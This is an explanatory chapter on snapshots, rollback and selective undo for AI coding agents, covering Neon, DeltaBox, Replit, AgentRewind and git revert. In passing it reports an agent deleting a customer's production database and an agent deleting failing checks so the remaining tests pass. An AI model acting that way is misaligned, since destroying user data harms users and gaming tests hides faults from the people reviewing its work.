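A Git worktree keeps an agent's file edits apart from the developer's, but both folders may connect to the same database. To undo the agent's changes to the database, the developer needs to restore its state from before the turn. The same problem arises with programs that the agent started or changed while they were running. Copying a whole database or machine at every prompt would be slow and expensive, so the products that save them use a storage method that postpones most of the copying.

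### Copy-on-write

A database or disk stores its data in many small blocks. A copy-on-write system makes a snapshot by recording which blocks currently make up the database or disk, without copying them. When a program later changes a block, the system writes the new version elsewhere, and the snapshot still points to the old one.

Suppose a database fills a million blocks and the agent changes 200 of them after a snapshot. The snapshot and the current database share the other 999,800, so the extra storage is 200 blocks. Making the snapshot is nearly instant however large the database is. But the system can't reuse an old block while any snapshot still refers to it, so if an agent deletes a large table, the disk space stays occupied until the snapshots that include it expire.

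Neon, a company that hosts Postgres databases, builds its service on this method. *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots* (Landgraf and Soto, 2025) explains that Neon stores every change as a difference from the previous state and can refer back to any earlier state without duplicating the data. A branch in Neon is a version of the database that can change separately while sharing its unchanged data with the original. To restore a snapshot, Neon points the branch at the older state.

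The same idea works for disks. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) built *DeltaBox*, a sandbox (an isolated environment where an agent runs its commands). The sandbox's disk is a stack of layers, and only the top one accepts changes. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To roll back, it switches to the earlier stack. In the code-repair runs they analysed, one step changed about 0.005% of the file system on average.

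Ordinary layered file systems copy an entire file into the top layer when a program first changes it, even if the change is one line. DeltaBox also shares the unchanged blocks within a file. For files between 128 and 256 KiB, this reduced the data written per edit from 320.5 to 174 KiB.

### A Replit rollback

Replit uses Neon branches for the databases of the applications that its agent builds. Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, describes what happens when a user previews a checkpoint from three days ago:

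1. Replit asks Neon for a branch of the database at the checkpoint's exact time.
2. Neon starts a temporary server for the branch, so anything the preview writes stays out of the current database.
3. Replit loads the Git commit for that checkpoint, along with the agent's memory from that moment.
4. It builds the old version of the application and runs it against the branch.

If the user then rolls back, Replit replaces the current database with the branch. It also resets the agent to the information it had at the time. Restoring code and data together prevents a common fault. If only the code were restored after the agent had renamed a column, the old code would look for a column that no longer exists.

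Soto, who writes for Neon, described the feature at its launch in May 2025. Replit describes it more cautiously in the current manual, where a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. The user has to select "Database" under the additional options, and this restores only the development database, which she and the agent use while building. The default protects data entered since the checkpoint, but it can leave old code running against a newer database. It suits a turn that changed only code, but if the turn reorganised the tables, the user will probably need to restore the database too.

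The production database, which holds the live application's data, has a separate recovery procedure. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a point-in-time restore, which returns the database to a moment the user picks. The Core plan keeps 7 days of history, and the Pro and Teams plans keep 28. The restore doesn't change the code, so to return both to the same moment, the user must also roll the application back to the matching checkpoint and publish it again. Mistakes with live data, such as the deletion of a customer's production database by Replit's agent in July 2025, call for this longer procedure.

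A restore also removes whatever customers entered after the chosen moment. If a shop has taken 300 orders since then, the database loses them, although the customers may already have paid. A developer with direct access to Neon's branches could avoid this by opening the old state as a separate branch and copying back only the damaged rows. That takes more skill and time than clicking a rollback button, so the restore cost r from the cost model can be much higher for a live database than for a folder of code.

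The list of checkpoints must also survive a restore, so Landgraf and Soto's demonstration program stores it in a separate database. If the list were in the application's own database, each restore would return it to its old state and lose track of the later checkpoints. Replit lets users roll forward again if they went back too far, but once they make new changes, the later checkpoints become part of an alternate branch of the history.

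### Snapshots that include running programs

Programs also hold data in memory, which a snapshot of the files doesn't include. An agent analysing a large dataset might spend ten minutes loading it, and would have to load it again after an ordinary file rollback.

E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, offers snapshots of the whole machine. According to Wu and colleagues, its service briefly pauses the sandbox, saves its files and memory, and lets it continue. Several new sandboxes can start from one snapshot, so an agent can try different fixes from the same point. CRIU, an open-source Linux tool, saves individual running programs instead. It stores a program's memory and list of open files, and can later recreate the program from them.

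A rollback has to restore files and memory from the same moment. If it restores only the files, for example, a program may keep using contents that are no longer on the disk. DeltaBox therefore pairs each saved disk state with a saved program state. It makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's program, which shares memory with the original through copy-on-write, and CRIU writes a durable copy in the background. To roll back, DeltaBox duplicates the frozen program.

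Dong and colleagues compared several methods by replaying recorded attempts to repair software. The attempts averaged about 26 saves and 28 restores each. CubeSandbox is Tencent's competitor to E2B.

| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then rerun the agent's commands | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
| CRIU with copied files | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
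| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox's developers made these measurements, running the competing systems on their own server. DeltaBox's task is also easier, because it restores programs inside a machine that is already running, while E2B and CubeSandbox restore the entire machine.

The difference in speed matters most for software that tries many alternatives automatically. In these tests, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 1–2% with DeltaBox. A person who rolls back once an hour would hardly notice E2B's half-second restore, so what the snapshot covers matters more to her than how fast it is.

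Saving memory takes far more storage than saving files. Each step in the code-repair runs changed an average of 12.2% of the program's memory. For a program using 1 GiB, that is about 125 MiB per snapshot, or 12 GiB for a hundred snapshots. At the measured rate, file changes on a 10 GiB disk would add only about 50 MiB over the same hundred steps.

CRAB, another research system, is designed to avoid unnecessary saving. According to Dong and colleagues, it inspects operating-system activity to decide how much each checkpoint should include. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) reports that CRAB also supplies stored responses after a restore so that the agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

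### How often to save

Saving more frequently interrupts the work more but reduces how much is lost after a failure. In 1974, John W. Young published an approximate solution to the problem of how often to save, for computers that crash during long calculations.

Let s be the time one snapshot takes, M the average time between failures, and T the time between snapshots. Saving uses up a fraction s/T of the running time. A failure can strike at any point between two snapshots, so on average it destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M. The fraction of time lost is therefore:

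Loss = s/T + T/(2M)

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative, −s/T² + 1/(2M), to zero gives the interval with the smallest loss:

T = √(2sM)

If a snapshot takes 2 seconds and failures come every 30 minutes, T is the square root of 2 × 2 × 1,800, or about 85 seconds. Saving snapshots and repeating lost work then take about 4.7% of the time. Doubling the interval to 170 seconds raises this only to 5.9%, so the exact interval isn't critical.

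The interval falls to about 62 seconds with E2B's measured save time of 1.07 seconds. DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the language model to reply, which added no delay in the tests. When s is close to zero, the formula sets no useful limit on how often to save, and storage becomes the main constraint.

Young's approximation assumes that someone notices a failure at once, so the latest snapshot is still good. That is reasonable for a crash, but an agent's error may go unnoticed until the user reviews the work, and every snapshot made in the meantime contains it.

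If she notices the error after a delay D, the average loss per error is D + T/2. With a delay of ten minutes and a snapshot every 85 seconds, that comes to about 642 seconds. Saving twice as often would reduce the loss by only 21 seconds, so she gains much more by noticing the error sooner.

She also needs a snapshot from before the error. If the system takes one every 85 seconds, it takes seven or eight in the ten minutes after the error, so it must keep at least nine. If she lets the agent work overnight and reviews the result eight hours later, it may need to keep about 340. Hermes keeps at most 20 per project, which would cover less than half an hour at this rate. Similarly, 7 days of database history don't help with an error that a customer reports on the eighth day.

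A system can reduce storage by keeping all recent snapshots but only some of the older ones. DeltaBox deletes a snapshot once the automated search can no longer return to it or to anything that depends on it. A product for human users can't use this test, because a reviewer might want to return to any snapshot.

Snapshots taken at fixed intervals also aren't timed to what the agent is doing. A snapshot taken just before a risky command is more useful than one taken while the agent reads files. Replit makes checkpoints after the agent completes a feature and before it tries to fix a critical problem, which is closer to what a reviewer needs than checkpoints made on a timer.

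### AgentRewind: letting the agent go back

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to restore a snapshot, a decision so far made by a person or a search program. It adds two tools. One lists up to 80 earlier points in the run, with a summary of what the agent did after each. The agent uses the other to pick a point to restore and to write a note for its next attempt, for example about an assumption that turned out to be false.

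The system then restores the project's files and the conversation to that point and adds the notes from all earlier attempts. It takes the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of running them again, so a command that sent a message doesn't send it twice.

The agent had help recognising that it was stuck. In the tests, a program checked each submission and reported the first requirement it failed. The feedback included a prompt to decide whether to repair the current work or go back.

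For the main test, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments. Each has 5 to 12 hidden requirements, and an attempt ends when the agent fails the same requirement five times in a row. They compared AgentRewind with three alternatives. Under "continue", the agent repairs its current work. Under "restart", it begins again with a record of earlier failures. Under "safety review", it continues while a second model blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. The table gives the share of assignments completed with two OpenAI models, averaged over three runs.

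| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One assignment shows where the gain can come from. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue a set of image files, including six deliberately broken ones it was supposed to leave unchanged. With the wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote the broken files with valid images. The agent that continued made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. The agent that restarted recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs each time, and failed in 26 attempts. AgentRewind returned to just before the catalogue program ran, kept the repairs, and completed the task with the right setting.

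Rewinding the conversation but not the files reduced the share of assignments GPT-5.4 completed to 43.9%, from 62.2% without any rewinding. When the system restored both but left out the notes, so that the agent could easily repeat a mistake it had forgotten, the share was 51.2%.

The size of the gain depends on the tasks. MettleBench consists of long assignments, and many involve operations that ordinary commands can't reverse, such as rewriting Git history, so rewinding can help a lot. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, AgentRewind completed 83.1% and Continue 78.7%, a difference of four tasks. With GPT-5.4 mini on MettleBench, AgentRewind completed more assignments than restarting did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Zhuang and colleagues also set no limit on running time or tokens (the units of text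 that models process), so a user can't judge from the success rates whether the extra attempts are worth paying for.

### A reviewer that can refuse

AgentRewind relies on the agent to judge its own progress. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can only request a rollback, and a reviewer decides whether to do it. The reviewer is the same language model with different instructions. It also checks the run on its own schedule, every four to eight steps by default, depending on how worrying the last check was.

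The reviewer is instructed to look first for a missing condition. If a door is locked, for example, the agent should find the key, since going back would only waste work. The reviewer orders a rollback when, for instance, the agent is repeating the same steps or has stopped learning anything new. To choose the restore point, the model narrows the history to the stretch where the trouble probably began, then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch that is free of the obstacle.

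The method keeps four kinds of information after a rollback: the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. It deliberately leaves out the agent's current situation. If the agent takes a key from a drawer and then goes back to an earlier point, it may remember where it found the key but must not assume that it still has it. Explanations of failure must also state the circumstances, such as "the oven did not work while unplugged", because "the oven does not work" could stop the agent from ever trying the oven again.

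Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and questions that require research with tools (GAIA). They ran it with three language models and compared it with five other methods, including ReAct, a standard agent loop without a recovery feature, and Reflexion, which learns from written feedback but doesn't restore earlier states.

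| Model | Average success | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 47.0% | 43.9% (Reflexion) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 62.9% (ReAct) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.5% | 73.5% (Reflexion) |

These gains are smaller than AgentRewind's on MettleBench, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. The method had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but Reflexion did slightly better on GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B.

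GA-Rollback, an earlier method that also restores previous states, did worse on average than ReAct with two of the three models. On ScienceWorld it rolled back about three times per task, versus about once for the new method. Rolling back too readily can discard good work, but the methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

It is also unclear how much the reviewer's timing matters. On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, the success rate was 73.4% when only the agent could trigger a review and 76.8% with the full method. But combining the agent's requests with a fixed schedule gave 69.0%, less than either trigger alone. Because the results are so uneven, differences of a few points between versions are weak evidence for any particular design.

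### The judgement left to the user

These systems take over part of what a user does when she interrupts. They recognise a dead end, choose where to resume and record what went wrong. The user may no longer need to watch for an agent that keeps repeating the same failed repair and press Escape to stop it. In the cost model, this lowers the error rate p.

It does not raise c, the share of the damage that a rollback removes. AgentRewind restores the project folder, but its developers state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to undo more. It gives agents tools for saving, restoring and branching, and covers local files, running programs and some remote services. For a remote service, it records a compensation, a new action that offsets the original one. When an agent changes a database through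 Planarian, for example, the system first saves the old values so that it can write them back.

Guo and colleagues report that this added only 1–3% to completion times in system and database administration tasks. Their most striking result is a fifteenfold improvement in score in a Mario video game where the agent could retry from saved points, which is weak evidence about office work. The method also works only if the service has an operation that reverses the change, so it can't undo sent emails.

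The user also still has to define success. MettleBench's checking program covered every requirement, while most real projects have only incomplete tests. The agent from the opening example, which deleted the failing checks, would have no reason to go back because all the remaining tests would pass. A reviewer built on the same model could make the same mistake. Neither the agent nor the reviewer can detect that the user has changed her mind or would have preferred the version the agent threw away.

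Automatic rollback can make the user's review harder. After a rewind, only a short note about the abandoned attempt remains in the agent's conversation, so if that attempt sent an email, the agent's closing message may not mention it. AgentRewind keeps a log of each abandoned branch. A product that lets agents rewind on their own should search such logs for calls to outside services and list those calls for the user at the end of the turn.

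## Linear, selective and regional undo

The rollbacks described so far return to an earlier point and drop everything that happened after it. If an agent makes one bad edit followed by two good ones, a user who rolls back the bad edit also loses the good ones. An undo model defines which past actions a user may reverse and what happens to later ones. Researchers in human-computer interaction have proposed alternatives to all-or-nothing rollback since the 1980s, mostly for text editors and drawing programs.

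### Linear undo and the loss of redo

A program with linear undo keeps a list of the user's actions and a pointer to the latest one still in effect. Each undo reverses that action and moves the pointer back one place, and each redo moves it forward again. To reverse the fifth most recent action, the user must first reverse the four that came after it.

The program also has to record enough to reverse each action. Prakash and Knister, in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, give the example of deleting the tenth character of a text. The editor can reverse the deletion only if it stored the deleted character as well as its position.

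Most applications discard undone actions once the user does something new, according to *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications* by Myers, Lai and colleagues. Someone who goes back ten steps to look at an old version and accidentally types one letter can't redo those steps.

Several early designs avoided this loss or gave users more control over redo:

- Archer, Conway and Schneider (1984) treated a session as a script that the user could change and run again. *Reflections on Undo* describes their model as three streams of actions: the user history, the active script and the pending script. The last of these holds actions that the user has undone but may still want to redo.
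- Vitter (1984), in *US&R*, added a "skip" command to undo and redo, and stored the history as a tree. New work after an undo starts a new branch, so the old branch survives. If a skip or redo could mean several things, the program lists them and asks.
- Yang's triadic model (1988) puts undone actions in a circular list. The user can rotate the list to choose which one to redo next.
- The text editor Emacs adds each reversal to the end of the history as a new action. The user can later undo the undo, and can always get back to any earlier state.

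Vitter's and Yang's models let a user remove one action from the middle of the history by undoing back to it and then redoing the other undone actions. Myers and colleagues object that this takes several steps and requires a deep understanding of how the program stores its history.

### Two ways to undo one action

Selective undo removes a chosen action directly. Suppose a document starts in state S and the user performs actions A, B and C, so that its present state is S·A·B·C. She now wants to undo A. The result depends on the model:

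- Linear undo returns to S and loses B and C.
- Replay goes back to S and performs the later actions without A, giving S·B·C.
- The inverse method leaves the present state in place and applies the reverse of A to it, giving S·A·B·C·A⁻¹.

Replay and the inverse method agree if moving A after B and C doesn't change the result. Then S·A·B·C equals S·B·C·A, and adding A⁻¹ at the end cancels A and leaves S·B·C. Edits to two unrelated files can be reordered in this way.

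Prakash and Knister's example of a circle shows that two methods of selective undo can give different results. The circle has a radius of 6. One action doubles the radius to 12, and the next sets it to 4. The user then undoes the doubling. The inverse method halves the current radius to 2, a size the circle never had before. The replay method starts again at 6, skips the doubling and sets the radius to 4.

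The order of undoing can also matter. If she halves the radius first and then undoes the second action, the radius ends up at 12, because undoing that action restores the value from just before it. In the opposite order, the radius returns to 6.

Some actions have no simple inverse. Myers and colleagues built Aquamarine, a painting program with selective undo, and chose replay because of tools such as flood fill, which recolours a connected area. Once the user has painted more on top, a second flood fill can't restore the old colour. An agent's search-and-replace has the same problem. If it changes every "total" to "sum", the reverse replacement also changes any "sum" that was already there.

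Replay can also cause problems when actions affect things outside the document. Aquamarine leaves "save file" out of its history so that a replay doesn't save the file again. For an agent, a replay would have to apply the recorded file changes without repeating the tool calls that produced them, much as AgentRewind takes earlier steps from a log.

### Checking for dependencies

In *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*, Berlage proposed an inverse method based only on the chosen command and the present state. The program reverses the command "if that is meaningful" and ignores what happened in between. This method is simple, but an executable reversal can still give an odd result, as in the circle example.

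Prakash and Knister's algorithm does take the intervening actions into account. It needs three functions from the application's designer. One detects whether two neighbouring actions conflict, one exchanges two that don't, and one finds an action's inverse. To undo A, the program does the following:

1. It copies the history from A to the end.
2. It checks whether A conflicts with the next action in the copy. If so, and the user has already undone that action, the program removes both the action and its reversal from the copy. If the action is still in effect, the program refuses to undo A.
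3. If there is no conflict, it exchanges the two actions and adjusts them where necessary.
4. It repeats this until A is at the end of the copy.
5. It applies the inverse of the adjusted A to the document and adds this reversal to the real history.

The adjustment matters even in plain text. Suppose one person inserts an "x" at position 4 of "abcd", and another then inserts a "y" at the start, giving "yabcxd". Undoing the first insertion by deleting the character at position 4 would remove the "c". After the exchange, the first insertion is at position 5, so the program deletes the "x".

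Sometimes neither selective method gives a sensible result. If A creates a circle and B resizes it, replaying the history without A leaves B with nothing to resize, while applying the inverse of A deletes the circle and loses the work done in B. The same problem arises when an agent creates a file and then edits it. The user can keep both actions or undo both. Myers and colleagues mention later systems for drawing programs that undo the dependent actions automatically, and studies in which people could predict what these systems would do.

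### Regional undo

A user may know which part of a document is wrong but not which action caused the error. Regional undo lets the user select an area and reverse only the actions that affected it, starting with the most recent. This order makes conflicts less likely than with other kinds of selective undo. Emacs offers regional undo, as does DistEdit, Prakash and Knister's editing toolkit.

An action can also lie partly inside the area and partly outside. In 2003, Li and Li proposed reversing only the part inside, which they called partial undo. This works well for a paragraph of prose, but in a program it can split a change that only makes sense as a whole.

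Restoring one file from a Git commit is a rough kind of regional undo for agents, where the region is the file, but it also removes any good edits made to that file after the commit.

### Three edits, one of them unwanted

Suppose an agent working on an online shop makes three edits in one turn:

- Edit A renames the function `total` to `order_total` and updates the one existing call to it.
- Edit B adds a receipt page, in a new file, that calls `order_total`.
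- Edit C fixes an unrelated rounding bug in the tax code.

The developer then learns that a partner's program calls the function by its old name, so she wants to undo A.

| Undo model | Receipt page | Bug fix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Lost | Lost | The shop works, with the old rounding bug |
| Replay of recorded text changes | Kept, calls `order_total` | Kept | The receipt page fails |
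| Inverse of the recorded text change | Kept, calls `order_total` | Kept | The receipt page fails |
| Inverse as a rename command | Kept, now calls `total` | Kept | Everything works |
| Selective undo that checks function names | Kept | Kept | The program refuses until she also undoes B |
| Regional, limited to the function's definition | Kept, calls `order_total` | Kept | The receipt page and the existing call both fail |

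The two selective methods give the same broken program if the editor recorded the edits as text changes. They differ if it recorded A as a command to rename a function wherever it appears. In that case, the inverse command also updates the receipt page, whereas a replay would add the page as the agent wrote it, with the wrong name.

Prakash and Knister's rule for text wouldn't catch the problem, because it treats two edits as conflicting only if they affect the same or neighbouring characters, and A and B are in different places. To detect the dependency, the conflict function would have to check whether B uses a name that A introduced.

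If the developer restores the old name and then asks the agent to add the receipt page again, the call will probably work. But a language model may write a different page the second time, and the developer would have to review the new one.

### Git revert

The command `git revert` already gives programmers a selective undo. The developer names an earlier commit, and Git applies the reverse of its changes to the current files and records the result as a new commit. As in Emacs, the reversal becomes part of the history, so she can later revert it too. She can revert A alone this way only if the agent committed the three edits separately, which is a good reason to ask for separate commits.

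Git compares three versions of each affected file: the current one, the one just after A, and the one just before A. Where the lines A changed are still as A left them, Git restores the old lines. If a later edit has altered the same lines, Git usually can't determine the correct result, so it reports a conflict, marks the competing versions in the file and stops until the developer edits the file or cancels the revert.

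In the shop example, Git restores the old function name and the old call without a conflict, but the receipt page fails the next time a customer opens it. If the agent had instead put its new call on the checkout line that A had already changed, for example to add up a second basket, that line would match neither of the earlier versions, and Git would stop.

The conflict takes more effort to resolve, but the developer learns about the dependency straight away. After a revert without conflicts, she knows only that the text merged cleanly, so she should run the tests before relying on the result.

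Selective undo can leave the files in a combination that nobody has ever run, so the user keeps the good work but has more to check. Linear undo returns the files to an earlier state, which the user may have already tested.

### How often programmers need it

*A longitudinal study of programmers' backtracking* (Yoon and Myers, 2014) measured how often programmers return code to an earlier state. It analysed 1,460 hours of detailed editing logs from 21 people and found 15,095 instances, or 10.3 per hour, ranging in size from one character to thousands. In 9.5% of the instances, or about one an hour, the editor's ordinary undo command couldn't have produced the same result, because the programmer kept some later work.

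Programmers made 34% of the reversals by hand, deleting or retyping code. Even if every selective case was among them, at least 24.5% of all reversals were done by hand when ordinary undo could have produced the same result. Some of these were probably tiny corrections that were quicker to type, but the figures still show that people often don't use an undo command that would work.

These programmers were reversing their own recent edits, so the 9.5% doesn't carry over directly to agents. A single agent turn can contain dozens of edits for different purposes, so undoing the whole turn can discard more good work. But users may also be more willing to discard code they didn't write.

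Yoon and Myers then built Azurite, an add-on for selective undo described in *Supporting Selective Undo in a Code Editor* (2015). It uses the inverse method, and when edits conflict, it shows a dialog where the programmer chooses how to resolve the conflict. It also has elaborate tools for searching the history, because someone who wants to undo one edit among hundreds first has to find it. *Micro-Versioning Tool to Support Experimentation* describes a later tool that addresses the same problem by showing a short list of possible reversals without the unsuitable ones.

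People's expectations of selective undo are also inconsistent. Before building Aquamarine, Myers and colleagues interviewed nine Photoshop users about a picture in which several stars were copies of one original. All nine thought the copies should stay if they undid the creation of the original. But eight expected the copies to change too if they undid a colour change made to the original before it was copied. The first answer fits the inverse method and the second fits replay. The developer with the renamed function probably wants a similar mixture, in which the receipt page stays but uses the old name.

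Eight people later tried Aquamarine itself. They all preferred a history list in which they could untick an action to remove it, and they all understood the tick boxes. But they were all surprised by what happened when they filled a shape with colour and then removed the shape. With the shape gone, the replayed fill usually spread over the whole background. These were small, informal studies of painting, but they suggest that selective undo is easy to use until one action depends on another.

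### Undoing part of an agent's turn

Agents' edits can also depend on each other in ways that comparing text can't detect. Prakash and Knister imagine one author changing the abstract of a paper and another reading it before changing a later section. The two edits don't overlap, but the second may make no sense without the first. Agents constantly read some files before editing others. If an agent reads a wrong comment that it wrote earlier and designs three functions around it, undoing the comment doesn't change the functions.

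An agent's tool calls leave a record of what it read, unlike a human author's reading. A product could use this record to list the edits the agent made after reading the text the user wants to undo. Many of the listed edits wouldn't depend on that text, because an agent reads far more than it uses.

For that reason, the product should warn the user instead of refusing. *Giving undo attention* (Abowd and Dix, 1992) examines what people need from undo in shared editors. Prakash and Knister cite its principle that a system shouldn't block an undo if the user could get the same effect by ordinary editing, and say that experience with DistEdit supports it. The developer could rename the function by hand, so a refusal would only slow her down.

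She can also ask the agent to restore the old name and keep everything else. This is often the quickest way to get the combination she wants, and the agent can fix the call on the receipt page at the same time. But this new edit may introduce errors, so she should compare the result with the files as they were before she asked.

### When a restore removes the way forward

Linear undo is much safer if the user can redo what she undid. She needs redo more for an agent's work than for her own typing, because she may not have read the discarded work closely and the agent may not produce it again.

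In August 2025, a Cursor user reported in *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history* that they could no longer find a way to reapply changes discarded by a restore, as they had previously been able to do. In version 1.4.5, the message shown before a restore said "you can always undo this later". Continuing the conversation reactivated the agent's messages from after the checkpoint but did not restore the file changes they described, so the agent carried on as if its edits were still there.

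One reply said the feature was working correctly. A later post reported that it worked on small examples and suggested that a second chat might have interfered with the saved state. Another user had started copying code to a second file after every edit because restores were breaking the indentation. The thread doesn't confirm a cause or a fix, so it is weak evidence about Cursor today.

A Git commit made just before the restore is a more reliable precaution. If the user regrets going back, she can recover the abandoned version from the commit. She can also retrieve a single good edit from a failed turn later, once she knows which edits were good. Hermes automatically takes a snapshot before each rollback, which gives similar protection to users who forget to commit.

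### Several users or agents

In a shared document, global undo reverses the latest action by anyone, while local undo reverses the latest action by the user who requests it. Suppose Ann performs A₁ and A₂ and a colleague performs B₁, B₂ and B₃, in the order A₁ B₁ A₂ B₂ B₃. Prakash and Knister argue that Ann would normally expect undo to reverse A₂, so they label each action in the history with its user and time. To undo A₂, their algorithm first moves it past B₂ and B₃ in the history, if there is no conflict.

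Editors have been slow to offer full selective undo. In 2015, Myers and colleagues wrote that Google Docs didn't seem to do anything sensible when several people edited the same area and one pressed undo. In *Introducing Selective Undo Features in a Collaborative Editor*, Yu complained that nearly three decades of research had produced no practical selective undo for collaborative editing. Yu added one to Emacs. Loro, a current software library for collaborative editing, follows a narrower rule that undo doesn't remove text other people inserted.

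With agents, the person who presses undo usually made none of the edits. If she started two agents on separate tasks, she will probably want to undo one agent's work and keep the other's, as in local undo. If one agent passed parts of a single task to subagents, she will want to undo everything that followed from her prompt, whichever agent did it. The Cursor user whose restore missed the subagents' changes got local undo but needed to undo all the changes that followed from the prompt. Products should therefore label each edit with both the prompt that led to it and the agent that made it.

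Until they do, giving each agent its own Git worktree avoids most of the problem. Once the developer has merged an agent's branch, `git revert` can still reverse the whole merge. But Git continues to count the branch's commits as merged, so merging the branch again won't restore their changes. To restore them, she has to revert the revert.

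## When the conversation and the world are restored to different points

Undoing an agent's edit leaves the edit in the conversation, along with anything the agent concluded from it, such as whether a test passed. The agent may then act on conclusions about a version of the files that no longer exists.

Like Claude Code, Cline lets users restore the code, the conversation or both. Each option leaves a different mismatch between the conversation and the actual state of the world.

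### One patch, three ways back

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a coding agent fixes a security hole in a file and runs the tests. The tests pass, and the conversation now contains `tests_passed=true`. Suppose the agent also emails the security team to announce the fix. The developer finds the patch clumsy and goes back to the prompt that asked for it.

| She restores | Work in the conversation | State of the file | Likely mistake |
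|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | Patch, passing tests, email | Vulnerable | The agent submits the vulnerable file |
| Conversation only | None | Patched | The agent patches the file again |
| Both | None | Vulnerable | The agent sends a second email |

Restoring only the code is the riskiest choice here, though a natural one for a developer who wants the agent to remember what it tried. The test result was true when the agent recorded it, and nothing later in the conversation contradicts it. If she types "tidy up and submit", the agent has no obvious reason to run the tests again. After a conversation-only restore, the agent will probably read the file before editing it and find a patch it has no record of writing, which is confusing but makes the mismatch visible.

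The tests of AgentRewind, which lets an agent restore its own checkpoints, seem to show the opposite. Zhuang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 completed 65.9% of the assignments when the system restored only the files, compared with 43.9% when it restored only the conversation. This is probably because a program checked every submission, so it would catch a false "tests passed", while damage left in the files kept causing trouble. The agent had also requested each rewind itself, whereas an agent may not be told when its user restores files from a menu.

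Restoring both is the best default, because the file and the conversation then agree. But the email is still in the security team's inbox, and the conversation no longer mentions it. According to Anthropic, after restoring a conversation, Claude Code puts the original prompt back in the input box so the user can edit or resend it. If that prompt asked for the email, resending the prompt unchanged will probably produce a second email.

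Hermes can leave the files and the conversation at different points without offering the user a choice. It restores the file snapshot the user picks but removes only the latest turn from the conversation. If the user takes the files back three turns, the conversation still describes two turns of work that the files no longer contain.

### A state that never occurred

In Wu and colleagues' model, a rollback may produce a combination of states that never existed before: the recorded states inside the recovery boundary, the present state of the outside world, and whatever states the remaining components end up in.

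In the code-only restore, the recovery boundary contains only the project's files. The rollback works as documented: it returns the files to the vulnerable version and leaves the conversation in its present state, which includes the passing tests. Both states occurred in the original run, but never at the same time, because the file was already patched when the test result entered the conversation.

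Wu and colleagues call the missing property "execution continuity", meaning that everything the agent carries across a restore should fit together as it could have in some run without a restore. A restore can break this by creating an impossible state, as with the patch. It can also create a possible state that allows an impossible next step. For example, an agent that returns to the moment before a payment holds an unused approval for a payment that has already gone through.

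### Five ways a correct restore goes wrong

Wu and colleagues distinguish five failures, none of which requires a damaged checkpoint or a fault in the rollback software:

- Incomplete coverage: the checkpoint omits something the agent relies on. An agent validates a deployment manifest, a file that describes how to put software into service, and records the result. The checkpoint includes that record but not the temporary workspace with the manifest. After a crash, the system rebuilds the workspace from a template, and the agent deploys a manifest that nobody validated.
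- Inconsistent state: the restored parts come from different moments. The patched file is an example, with the conversation from after the tests and the workspace from before the patch.
- Changed outside world: the agent's information was right at the checkpoint but is now out of date. An agent saves a list of employees who may receive confidential documents, and one of them then leaves the company. After a rollback, the agent uses the old list and sends the documents to a former employee.
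- Divergent replay: the agent repeats a step and gets a different result. A release agent runs a random selection of tests, which finds a defect, but the run crashes before saving the result. The repeated run draws different tests and passes.
- Unrecorded external effect: the rollback removes the record of something the agent did in the outside world. An agent creates a new access credential for a cloud service and crashes before noting its identifier. After the restore it creates another one, and the first stays active with nobody keeping track of it.

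Repeating a divergent replay makes it more likely that a defect will pass the tests at least once. If a random selection of tests catches the defect 90% of the time, each run has a 10% chance of missing it. Over ten independent replays, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A user who keeps rolling back until the tests pass may therefore accept a run that passed by chance and still contains the defect.

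### How often the failures appeared

To measure these failures, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems (1,735 runs). They let each task finish, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own rollback, and repeated later steps where necessary. AI agents worked out which steps depended on which states and looked for the five failures.

LangGraph and CrewAI, two of the systems, are toolkits for building agents. Their checkpoints save an agent's messages and progress but not its files. The table gives the share of runs with each failure, calculated from the published counts.

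| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | 86.5% | 94.5% | 73.2% | 81.8% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent state | 0% | 0% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 0% | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | 28.5% | 0% | 12.7% | 0% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| Divergent replay | 65.7% | 79.5% | 63.4% | 79.3% | 50.4% | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded external effect | 4.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

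E2B had no failures of the first two kinds because it saves the whole machine, including files and memory, at one moment. Hermes and Cline had inconsistent states in about 70% of runs because they can restore files and conversations to different points. A Cline user who always restores both should see fewer inconsistent states.

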